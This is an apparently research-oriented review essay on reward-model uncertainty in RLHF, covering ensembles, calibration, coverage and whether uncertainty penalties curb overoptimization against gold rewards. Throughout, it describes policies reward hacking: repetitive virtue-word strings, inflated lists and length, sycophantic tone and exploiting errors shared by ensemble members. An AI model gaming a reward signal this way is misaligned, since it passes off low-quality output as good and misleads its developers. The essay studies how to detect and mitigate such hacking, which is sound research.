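# Judging reward-model uncertainty by its effects on overoptimization and active learning

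## Reward models, uncertainty intervals and why coverage is hard to check

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to express how good people would find the response. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgment because people can't rate each of the millions of outputs that training produces. Some reward models also return a second number that measures how uncertain the score is. Developers hope to use it to decide which high scores to distrust or which outputs to show people next. It is hard to check whether this second number is reliable, because no one observes the true reward that the score estimates.

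### From comparisons to scores

People seldom supply reward values. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, is often much easier than writing an ideal answer. Take a prompt that asks for an example of a company that gives back to the community. One response, y, names a company and describes its donations. Another, y′, names a company and stops. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, converts the scores of the two responses into the probability that an annotator prefers the first:

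p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the other.

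Developers then optimize against the scores, mainly in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows, the kept responses move away from the language model's ordinary output, and researchers express the distance as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For best-of-n they use log n − (n−1)/n, which comes to 1.8 for n = 16 and 8.4 for n = 12,500. (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, treat this as an upper bound.) Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. It looks for the policy π, meaning the language model considered as a rule for producing responses, that maximizes

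E[r(x,y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the starting policy and τ sets how strongly the objective holds π close to it.

Both procedures select responses with unusually high scores. A response can score that high because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it, and harder optimization finds more of both kinds. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the learned score, or proxy reward, usually keeps rising while true quality improves for a while and then often declines. This later stage is called overoptimization. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) shows an extreme case with the prompt about the company. After long training, the language model answered with strings such as "quality and quality and ensure quality". The proxy reward for this text was 7.1, while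 a larger reward model used as the ground truth gave it −0.9.

### Turning a score into an interval

Yang and colleagues expect errors of this kind to be worst where the reward model had little training data. Uncertainty that more data would reduce is called epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is the noise in the labels themselves, which stays however many labels arrive: two attentive people may simply differ over whether a short answer beats a long one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, gives the standard way of separating them. Let Y be 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for the parameters of the reward model, about which the data leave some doubt. Then

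Var(Y | x) = Var_θ(E[Y | x, θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | x, θ]),

with the epistemic part first and the aleatoric part second. Suppose every plausible θ gives a preference probability of 0.5. The variance is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric; the pair is a toss-up and further labels would only confirm that. Now suppose half the plausible settings give 0.1 and half give 0.9. The average is again 0.5 and the total again 0.25, but 0.16 of it is epistemic. A single reward model with an output of 0.5 does not distinguish these cases.

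The most common assumption is that the reward r is a fixed function and that all label noise comes from the random choice in the Bradley-Terry model, so any uncertainty about r is epistemic. Some researchers include random noise in the reward itself, so in their models a wide interval may reflect noisy judgments rather than a shortage of data.

Most work estimates epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, several reward models whose disagreement serves as the measure. Coste and colleagues train five copies of one pretrained network on identical data. The copies differ only in the random starting values of the output layer and in the order in which the data arrive. From the K scores r₁, …, r_K of a response one computes a mean, a spread and an interval:

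r = (1/K) Σ r_k,  u = √( Σ (r_k − r)² / (K−1) ),  [r − βu, r + βu],

where β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Some invented scores show the effect. Let five members give the plain answer about a named company 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.1, and give a repetitive answer full of corporate virtue words 4.0, 0.5, 2.5, −1.0 and 1.5. The plain answer has a mean of 1.1 and a spread of 0.16, so with β = 2 its interval runs from 0.8 to 1.4. The repetitive answer has the higher mean, 1.5, but a spread of 1.9 and an interval from −2.3 to 5.3. Best-of-n on the mean would keep the repetitive answer.

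Setting β = 2 would give roughly a 95% interval only if the errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation u. But u measures how much the score depends on the random seed, not how large the error is. When ensemble members share a mistake, their scores agree, so u can be small even if the error is large. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues show a real reply that was long and irrelevant, yet every member of an ensemble gave it a positive score.

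Some substitutes for the ensemble take less compute. A Bayesian last layer puts a probability distribution over the weights of the network's final linear layer and derives u from it. Dropout runs a single network repeatedly with random parts switched off and uses the spread of the scores as u.

Ensembles also have a problem because training with the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between scores. Adding any constant C(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so each member may settle on a different constant. If the fifth member in the example had added 5 to every score for this prompt, it would have given the plain answer 6.1 instead of 1.1, and u would have risen from 0.16 to 2.2 with no change in any predicted preference. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the median or minimum across members is then meaningless. They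 add a small penalty on (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))² during training, which pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook.

### Calibration, coverage and rank correlation

Three properties of a reward model with uncertainty are easily confused, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

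The calibration of preference probabilities is the easiest property to check. The probabilities are calibrated if annotators choose the favoured response in 70% of the pairs with a predicted probability of 0.7, and likewise at other levels. This can be checked with ordinary comparison labels by sorting the predictions into bins and comparing the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. Coverage is the share of cases in which the interval [r − βu, r + βu] contains the true reward. Rank correlation between u and error measures only whether responses with a larger u also tend to have larger errors. Multiplying every u by ten doesn't change the rank correlation but makes the intervals ten times as wide, which can raise coverage from far too low to nearly complete.

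Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The predicted probabilities matched the frequency of human choices well, but u, the disagreement within the ensemble, was only weakly related to error. To test u, they needed the true probability for each pair, so they trained an oracle, a reward model fitted to the full set of human labels, and drew new labels from its predictions. This meant the aleatoric uncertainty was known exactly. They measured a model's error on a pair by the KL divergence between its predicted distribution and the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and u was at most 0.36. The two results are compatible because predictions that are too high can offset predictions that are too low within a bin. The bin can then look right even when many of its predictions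 are wrong, and the wrong predictions need not have a large u.

Coverage itself comes in two strengths, which Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, define as follows. Let X be a randomly drawn pair of prompt and response, R its reward, I(X) the interval and α the tolerated share of misses. Marginal coverage requires

P[R ∈ I(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

and conditional coverage requires

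P[R ∈ I(X) | X = x] ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Marginal coverage is an average over all responses. Suppose the intervals always contain the reward for the ordinary 90% of responses, but only half the time for the unusual 10%. Marginal coverage is then exactly 95%. But an optimizer that favours high scores may well select most of its responses from the unusual 10%, where the intervals miss the reward half the time.

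Pan and colleagues guarantee marginal coverage with conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from errors on held-out labelled data. The guarantee holds for a calibration set of any finite size, provided that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that they come from the same source. The paper proves conditional coverage only in the limit as the calibration set grows to infinity, and under extra assumptions, including that the estimated reward distribution converges to the true one.

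### Obstacles to measuring coverage

Computing coverage requires knowing R, but a comparison label gives only one bit of information about the difference between two rewards. One could estimate that difference by asking many people about the same pair and inverting the Bradley-Terry formula, but this would take too long. If the true preference probability is 0.73, a hundred independent labels determine the reward difference only to within about ±0.44 at 95% confidence. At five minutes per comparison, as Gleave and Irving assume, those labels would take more than eight hours of work for one pair. The result would also be an average over people who disagree. Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates between annotators of 60% to 75%.

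Numerical ratings avoid part of the difficulty, and Pan and colleagues use datasets that have them, with scores for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm. But each rating is one noisy judgment on a conventional scale. An interval that covers 90% of ratings has to allow for the noise in the next rating, so its width mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. The main comparison of methods by Pan and colleagues reports prediction error on the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty, rather than coverage.

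The constant C(x) also makes coverage hard to check. If the data do not determine the zero point of the reward for a prompt, then the true reward of a response, and whether an interval contains it, depends on the convention chosen for that zero point. The penalty that centres each pair of responses supplies one such convention. It makes the ensemble members comparable with each other, but it also gives a pair of excellent answers to one prompt the same midpoint as a pair of useless answers to another. Coverage of reward differences between responses to the same prompt avoids this problem because the constant cancels.

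What weighs most heavily, I would say on any reading of the evidence, is the timing.

Coverage is hard to check because the responses that matter appear only after optimization, when the labelled data have already been collected. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size that differed only in their random seeds. The models' accuracies on held-out comparisons were almost identical, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on two of the three tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Good coverage on held-out data would be no more reliable a guide to these top-ranked responses than good accuracy was. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during policy optimization may affect the reliability of their intervals.

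To correct for the shift, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, have a language model judge each response and reduce its verdict to a few categories. At every training step, they reweight the labelled cases so that the mix of categories matches that of the current policy's output. This works if responses in the same category have about the same distribution of true reward before and after optimization, and if the policy produces no category that is missing from the labelled data. A policy that has learned to exploit a flaw in the judge would violate the first condition, and detecting this would require new labels on its outputs.

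Researchers can measure coverage directly when they simulate data from a reward they have chosen. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) derived confidence intervals for a reward that is a linear function of known features, then simulated annotators whose choices followed a linear reward with three fixed coefficients. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true reward in 92% to 95% of trials, depending on the response and on whether the sample held 200, 400 or 600 comparisons. This confirms the derivation for data that obey its assumptions. They also applied the method to 42,306 real comparison pairs, with 2,048 features from a language model, but had no true reward to check those intervals against.

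### A gold reward model as the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the compromise that much later work relies on. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model at every stage.

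Gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. It therefore peaked at d = a/(2b). The team chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. Coste and colleagues rebuilt the setup with openly available models and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

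The setup is useful because it provides a gold score for every response, including the degenerate ones that appear late in optimization. Measuring coverage still requires putting proxy and gold scores on a common scale, because their zero points and units differ. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also had to rescale the proxies, because labels that always favour the response with the higher gold score carry no information about the size of the difference. Different choices of shift and scale would give different coverage for the same intervals. The gold reward is also still the output of a neural network. In their own experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues worried that a large evaluator trained on the same data as the smaller reward models might share their errors, so they added a second judge that had not been trained on those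 data.

Much of the literature therefore judges u by the result of a procedure that uses it, which is a downstream test, and leaves aside intrinsic tests, which compare the estimate directly with labelled data, as the accuracy and calibration metrics of *RewardUQ* do. Three downstream tests recur:

- In the warning test, researchers examine whether u rises on the responses for which proxy reward climbs and gold reward falls.
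- In the penalty test, they optimize a lowered score such as r − λu, where λ is the penalty weight, and measure whether gold reward ends up higher; in the invented example, λ = 1 puts the plain answer (0.9) ahead of the repetitive one (−0.4).
- In the labelling test, they send the comparisons with the largest uncertainty to annotators first, and measure whether the reward model reaches a given accuracy with fewer labels than random selection would need.

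## Does uncertainty predict where gold reward falls?

For the warning test, researchers need a measure of how far the reward model overrates a response. Let g(x,y) be the gold reward of a response. With proxy and gold on a common scale, the gap between them is

Δ(x,y) = r(x,y) − g(x,y).

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the proxy reward far exceeding the true reward. An uncertainty estimate u, computed without gold labels, passes the test if it predicts the difference Δ between the two rewards.

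An uncertainty estimate can predict where gold reward falls in two ways, over time and within a prompt, and it may succeed at one but fail at the other. It predicts over time if the average u of a policy's responses rises as the average gap widens, so a developer who watches u can tell when to stop a run. It predicts within a prompt if, among several responses to the same prompt at the same KL divergence, u is largest for those that the proxy overrates most. A developer choosing among sixteen candidate answers needs prediction within a prompt.

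### The turn in gold reward

A warning given during optimization has to come before gold reward peaks, and the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues shows where that peak is. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, gold reward is d(a − b·d). It peaks at d = a/(2b), after a gain of a²/(4b), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, gold reward peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses.

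The gap between proxy and gold reward opens long before gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d. If it is 1.5·d in the example, the gap is 0.5·d + 0.25·d². At d = 1 the gap is 0.75, but gold reward is still rising. Gold reward starts to fall only when the gap grows faster than proxy reward, so a useful warning has to signal that point.

A high correlation between u and the gap is not enough to predict where gold reward falls. If u is always half the gap, the correlation is perfect, but a developer who estimates gold reward as r − u would expect the peak at d = 5, by which point the policy scores worse than it did at the start. If u were twice the gap, the same developer would stop at d = 0.5 and miss more than half of the possible gain. Gold labels from earlier runs could correct the scale of u if the new run resembles those runs.

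Part of the gap is also harmless to the direction of gold reward. If the proxy equals gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, each additional point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold reward. With a gold variance of 2 and a noise variance of 1, two thirds of every gain is real, however hard one optimizes. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure. They attribute the fall itself mostly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of the reward model on responses unlike its training data, and link it to the coefficient b. An estimate that picks up only the noise would warn of disappointing gains but not of a decline.

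Like reward-model uncertainty, KL divergence can warn of overoptimization without gold labels. When Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a developer could use one run with gold labels to decide where to stop the next. The threshold does not carry over between methods, since reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, and its curve has a different form, d(a − b·log d). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that a policy can exploit some flaws, for instance by adopting a sycophantic tone, with little effect on the overall KL divergence. An uncertainty estimate u is worth computing if it catches such cases or locates the peak in gold reward better than KL divergence does.

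### Growing disagreement and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues studied how disagreement between reward models develops under optimization. For each task and model size, they took five pretraining runs of the language model T5 and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. The three sizes ranged from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles accurately.

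These models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but their scores differed more under best-of-n selection as n grew. An average Reddit summary scored 0.67 with the 3-billion-parameter models. When one of them was used to select the best of 64 summaries, it scored the selected summary at 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run scored that summary at 2.63, and models from other pretraining runs scored it at 2.35. The gap between the selecting model's score and the scores from other pretraining runs was 0.15 at n = 2 and 0.53 at n = 64. During reinforcement learning, the team sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and computed the rank correlation between the scores of each pair of reward models. The correlation fell during training, especially under a weak KL penalty, and was lower for models from different pretraining runs.

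So disagreement grows with optimization, and an ensemble whose members share a pretraining run understates it. But this growth does not predict where gold reward starts to fall. Disagreement was already widening between n = 2 and n = 4, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues report outright falls in their larger evaluator's score for reinforcement learning, which moves the policy much further.

Gold reward sometimes falls without any disagreement among ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five behaviors that policies learned because every ensemble member rewarded them. Lists made up about 8% of assistant replies in the preference data, but roughly 50% of replies after training against the ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the post. News summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, leaving fewer details that could be wrong.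 Their explanation is that ensemble members disagree near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, found that an ensemble was similarly insensitive to unfamiliar material. The spread among its five reward models was about the same on ordinary chat as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. They did not compare proxy with gold reward on these sets, so it is unknown whether the ensemble's scores there were wrong.

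Disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each member's score as true quality plus an error. If we add any amount h(x,y) to a response's true quality and subtract it from every member's error, all the scores and u stay the same, but the error of the ensemble mean changes by h. Telling these cases apart therefore requires evidence of quality from outside the scores or a further assumption.

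The same paper separates an error c common to all K members from an independent error that each member has on its own. If the latter has variance s², then

Var(error of the mean) = Var(c) + s²/K, and the average of u² is s².

If the five members of an ensemble have a common error with variance 1 and individual errors with variance 0.1, their mean has an error variance of 1.02 and u² averages 0.1. If another five have no common error and individual errors with variance 1, their mean has an error variance of 0.2 and u² averages 1. The second ensemble has, on average, ten times the u² of the first but about a fifth of the error variance.

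### Last-layer uncertainty over a training run

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, plotted u directly against the gap. Their estimate needs only one reward model. It uses the embedding e of a response, the vector of numbers that the final linear layer turns into a score:

u(x,y) = c·√(eᵀM⁻¹e), with M = εI + Σ eᵢeᵢᵀ.

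The sum runs over the responses in the reward model's training data, ε is a small constant, I is the identity matrix and c sets the scale. M measures how much training data lies in each direction of the embedding space. For example, if embeddings have two components and M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, a response with embedding (1, 0) lies in the direction with more data and gets u = 0.1c, while (0, 1) gets u = c. The paper proves that, for infinitely wide networks, there is a chosen probability that the score's error is at most u plus a constant. In practice the team drops the constant and picks c² from four candidate values by trial, so the resulting intervals have no stated probability of containing the true reward.

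The experiments used gold models with 13 billion parameters and proxies with 7 billion, on assistant dialogues and Reddit summaries. Zhang and colleagues switched off the KL penalty to provoke severe overoptimization, trained for 1,500 steps, and recorded proxy reward, gold reward and u every ten steps. On both datasets, u rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, chosen to match the single model in total size, followed the gap less closely, and on the summaries its u did not rise steadily with the gap. Increasing the ensemble to five models did not improve the results.

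They also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with an embedding's distance from known examples. Its u correlated with the gap between proxy and gold reward too. On the summaries, however, u rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the gap was still small, so a developer who relied on it would have stopped training without good reason.

Zhang and colleagues then used u in an optimization method called AdvPO. Most uncertainty penalties lower the score of each response by its own u. AdvPO instead searches the range of final-layer weights compatible with the data for those that give the policy's responses the lowest average score relative to a set of reference responses. It then trains the policy to raise its score under those weights. This is less pessimistic because deviations in opposite directions cancel in the average, whereas separate penalties add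 up. In the runs with a gold model, AdvPO kept gold reward high and u stable.

When the reward models were trained on human preferences, GPT-4 compared the responses, and human annotators decided the cases where it called a tie or its verdict changed with the order of presentation. AdvPO beat standard reinforcement learning on 31% of assistant prompts and lost on 20%. On summaries it won 75% and lost 18%. But a good part of this lead comes from the reference responses AdvPO uses. Against reinforcement learning that also used them, AdvPO won 35.5% to 25% on assistant prompts and 55% to 39% on summaries. These comparisons covered 200 assistant prompts and 100 summarization prompts, so the 95% margins on the leads are about ±11 and ±19 points, and neither lead is clearly different from zero. The team also chose the standard model by validation reward alone, but chose the final AdvPO model partly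 by avoiding a continuous rise in u. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from using u as a stopping signal, which the experiment did not test separately.

### A correlation that drift alone can produce

A plot of u against the gap over a run can show a strong correlation even if u contains no information about individual responses. Suppose the average gap rises steadily from 0 to 4 during training while the average u rises from 4 to 8, and each response deviates from both averages by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The averages at successive steps then correlate almost perfectly, and pooling single responses from the whole run still gives a correlation of 0.57. Among responses from any one step, the correlation is zero, so picking the response with the smallest u is no better than picking at random.

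In this example, any quantity that grows during training, such as KL divergence or the step count, would do as well as u. The plots from Zhang and colleagues and the variance traces from Coste and colleagues both follow whole runs, so neither rules out this explanation without a control for KL divergence. They still provide some evidence, because the small ensemble's and the Gaussian process's uncertainty each diverged from the gap on the summaries, even though 1,500 steps of drift could have helped them track it.

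The reverse is just as possible. If all ensemble members overrate lists by the same amount, their disagreement may correctly identify the worst of sixteen responses even as gold reward falls because all sixteen are lists.

### Which response is overrated

Best-of-n suits the test within a prompt because all candidates come from one policy, so drift over training cannot help u predict where gold reward falls. Eisenstein and colleagues compared four ways of combining the same five scores, including the mean, which ignores disagreement, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score of responses on which the ensemble members disagree. If u picked out the overrated responses, subtracting it should lead to better choices. The table gives win rates for ensembles whose members have different pretraining seeds. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the larger evaluator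 preferred the chosen response to one from the starting policy.

| Score used for selection | Reddit summaries, 3B models, n = 64 | Reddit summaries, 220M models, n = 64 | Assistant replies, 3B models, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 68.5% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 90.0% | 72.1% | 81.6% |
| Median | 88.9% | 71.5% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 88.3% | 72.7% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 73.1% | 79.7% |

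Nearly all of the improvement comes from averaging. Subtracting the deviation raised results by one point for the smallest models on summaries and lowered results by up to two points elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab found a similar result with five judges that each scored 32 candidate answers to school math problems. A score penalized for uncertainty selected a correct answer for 10.8% of the test problems, compared with 10.0% for the plain mean, a difference well within sampling error. Their answer generator solved only 3% of the problems, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

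Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) offer a reason for these small effects in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a gold model, then measured the correlation between the two models' disagreement and gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on samples from the starting policy. It was −0.70 on samples from a second policy, which they trained to write responses that one reward model scored high and the other low. Proxy scores were similar in the two sets of samples, so a low gold reward meant a large gap between proxy and gold reward.

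Strong disagreement thus suggests a low gold reward, but gold reward can also be low when the models agree. A search for disagreement cannot find responses that both models overrate. Ordinary training also rarely leads to such extremes. Bukharin and colleagues counted the prompts for which a policy found a response with an above-average proxy score and a gold score at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The adversarial policy found one for more than 90% of prompts, while a policy trained on the proxy for three times the best number of steps found one for fewer than 3%.

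Measures of distance from typical responses have done better than disagreement on individual outputs. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), GPT-4 labelled a trained policy's responses as hacked or normal according to a list of known patterns. In the reward model's compressed internal representation, the hacked responses were consistently further from the starting policy's responses than the normal ones were. The labels don't cover kinds of hacking that weren't on the list.

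In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) avoided that limitation by using questions with checkable answers. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses and used its prediction error as the uncertainty, u. On the mathematics set GSM8K, the highest-scoring of 512 answers was correct 71.5% of the time, down from a peak of 79.3% with fewer candidates. Choosing the answer by lowest u alone gave 80.3% accuracy, and combining u with the score gave 81.1%.

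The contrast was larger on BigBench-Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks unlike the mathematics the small network had trained on. Selection by score fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, while selection by u alone reached 22.1%, higher than selection by score achieved with any number of candidates. Combining the two gave only 11.0%.

This is the clearest evidence that some u can separate good from bad responses to one prompt. It is less clear that u measures doubt about the score. Among responses with equal scores, anything that predicts gold reward also predicts the gap, Δ = r − g. A small prediction error means that an answer is typical of the policy, and on questions with one right answer, typical answers may be more likely to be correct. The choice of features also matters. When Yu and colleagues had the small network predict the output of a random network instead, the accuracy of selecting by u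 alone on GSM8K dropped to 72.9%.

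## Does penalizing uncertainty raise gold reward?

An uncertainty estimate that is only loosely related to error may still improve results when a developer acts on it. The penalty test measures this improvement as the gain in gold reward from pessimistic optimization, which means optimizing a score lowered where the reward model is uncertain. For best-of-n, let y_λ be the candidate with the highest value of r − λu. The gain is

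G(λ) = E[g(x, y_λ)] − E[g(x, y₀)],

where y₀ is the choice without a penalty. For reinforcement learning, y_λ and y₀ come from two policies trained on the two scores with the same KL weight.

To test whether an uncertainty penalty raises gold reward, the two scores compared must differ only in the penalty. Many studies instead compare a penalized ensemble with a single reward model, so their gains include the benefit of averaging several scores, which requires no uncertainty estimate.

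### The penalized objectives

For an ensemble with scores r₁, …, r_K, mean r and standard deviation u, researchers mostly optimize one of four scores:

- the mean, r
- the worst case, min r_k
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, r − λu²
- the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, r − λu

The two invented answers about a charitable company show how these methods differ. The repetitive answer has the higher mean score but the lower minimum, −1.0 against 0.9. It also scores lower under the variance penalty for any λ above 0.11, and under the standard-deviation penalty for any λ above 0.23. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles u but quadruples u², so λ has to be halved to keep the same choices.

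The model of independent normal noise from the warning test also explains why lowering uncertain scores can raise gold reward. If the noise variance u² differs between responses, and true quality has mean m and variance s², the expected quality of a response is

E[g | r, u] = m + (r − m) · s²/(s² + u²).

Suppose quality has mean m = 0 and standard deviation s = 1. A response with score r = 3 and uncertainty u = 1 has an expected quality of 1.5, while one with r = 2 and u = 0.5 has 1.6, so the response with the lower score is the better choice. The correction is proportional to r − m, so an uncertain score below the average should go up. Subtracting λu lowers every uncertain score, but it works as a rough substitute because selection favors high scores, which the correction also lowers. If u is the same for every candidate, the penalty lowers all scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

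### Ensembles under label noise

Coste and colleagues ran the founding study. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the language model 1.4 billion, and the main proxies 44 million. They trained five-member ensembles on comparisons for 46,000 prompts, once with the gold model's labels intact and once with 25% of them flipped. For best-of-n, they drew up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

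With intact labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all improved final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and none overoptimized. The mean did as well as the minimum and the variance penalty, so this half of the experiment supports averaging but not the uncertainty estimate.

With flipped labels, the gain over single models reached about 75%. Here optimizing the ensemble mean did lead to overoptimization, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. This is the study's best evidence that the penalty itself helps. It probably helps because each ensemble member fits the flipped labels differently, so the resulting errors show up as disagreement. The two percentages are hard to compare, however, because they depend on where the gold score has its zero, and single models trained on noisy labels probably set a lower baseline.

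In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing gold reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop overoptimization, which reduced performance considerably. With noisy labels, the mean performed best at a KL weight of 0.1, ten times the weight that suited the pessimistic scores. Pessimism thus replaced part of the KL penalty and left the policy freer to move away from its starting point. The ensembles still outperformed a single model when Coste and colleagues varied the amount of training data and increased the proxies to 1.3 billion parameters. Adding a fourth ensemble member improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth hardly helped.

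Coste and colleagues also tracked the ensemble's variance during reinforcement learning. When the policy optimized the mean, variance almost tripled with intact labels and grew about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Under the variance penalty with λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20% with noisy labels. They took this as a sign that the penalty prevents the policy from exploiting members that overestimate the reward. But a policy trained to keep variance low will do so whether or not variance is related to error, so only the gold scores can show whether the penalty helped.

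### How large the penalty should be

Coste and colleagues reported their best-of-n results for the best-performing value of λ, 0.5. A developer without gold labels could not choose λ this way, but they found that most reasonable values worked well. The invented example suggests one reason. Best-of-n depends only on the ranking of candidates, so once λ is large enough to push a badly overrated response out of first place, raising it further may not change which response is chosen. When labels are noisy, λ cannot be lowered all the way to 0 without hurting results, because λ = 0 gives the plain mean, which overoptimized.

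Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for λ instead of tuning it. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed reward distribution p of a response with a worse one, Q, at a cost of τ · KL(Q ‖ p), where τ is the KL weight from the reinforcement learning objective. The worst case is

r̃ = −τ · log E_p[e^(−r/τ)].

For an ensemble, the expectation is an average over members. As τ grows, r̃ approaches the mean, and as τ shrinks towards zero, r̃ approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, r̃ is exactly r − u²/(2τ), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2τ). The usual scores are therefore special cases of one formula, and they differ in the adversary's power and the assumed shape of p.

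The normal version can be very inaccurate when τ is small. For the repetitive answer with τ = 0.25, it gives −5.75, while the exact formula gives −0.6 and no member scored the answer below −1.0. Setting λ = 1/(2τ) also conflicts with practice, since the KL weight of 0.01 used by Coste and colleagues would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times their best value for best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues allow the two weights to differ, and suggest that a tuned λ may be compensating for a variance that is too large or too small.

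They also point out that the variance of a small ensemble is imprecise. Its relative standard error is √(2/(K−1)), or 71% for five members. If two responses have the same true variance and the members' scores are normal, the larger of the two estimates is at least twice the smaller about half the time. A penalty based on such estimates reorders equally uncertain responses at random, and this noise does more harm as λ grows.

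### Separating the penalty from the averaging

Using a single reward model separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of averaging. Yang and colleagues put a normal distribution around the fine-tuned weights of a trained proxy with 70 million parameters. This gives each score a variance but leaves the score unchanged, so setting λ to zero gives exactly the original model's choices. They selected among up to 12,500 responses per prompt and scored the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Selecting by the plain score led to overoptimization at high KL divergence, and the penalties improved gold reward considerably. Penalizing the standard deviation or the variance gave similar results, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance at low KL divergence.

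Yang and colleagues also applied their penalty to ensembles. They combined the members' uncertainties as (1/K)·√(Σ u_k²), which assumes that the members' errors are independent. Five members with equal uncertainty then have a joint uncertainty 45% of a single member's. If all five share the same error, averaging does not reduce it, and the penalty is less than half the size it should be.

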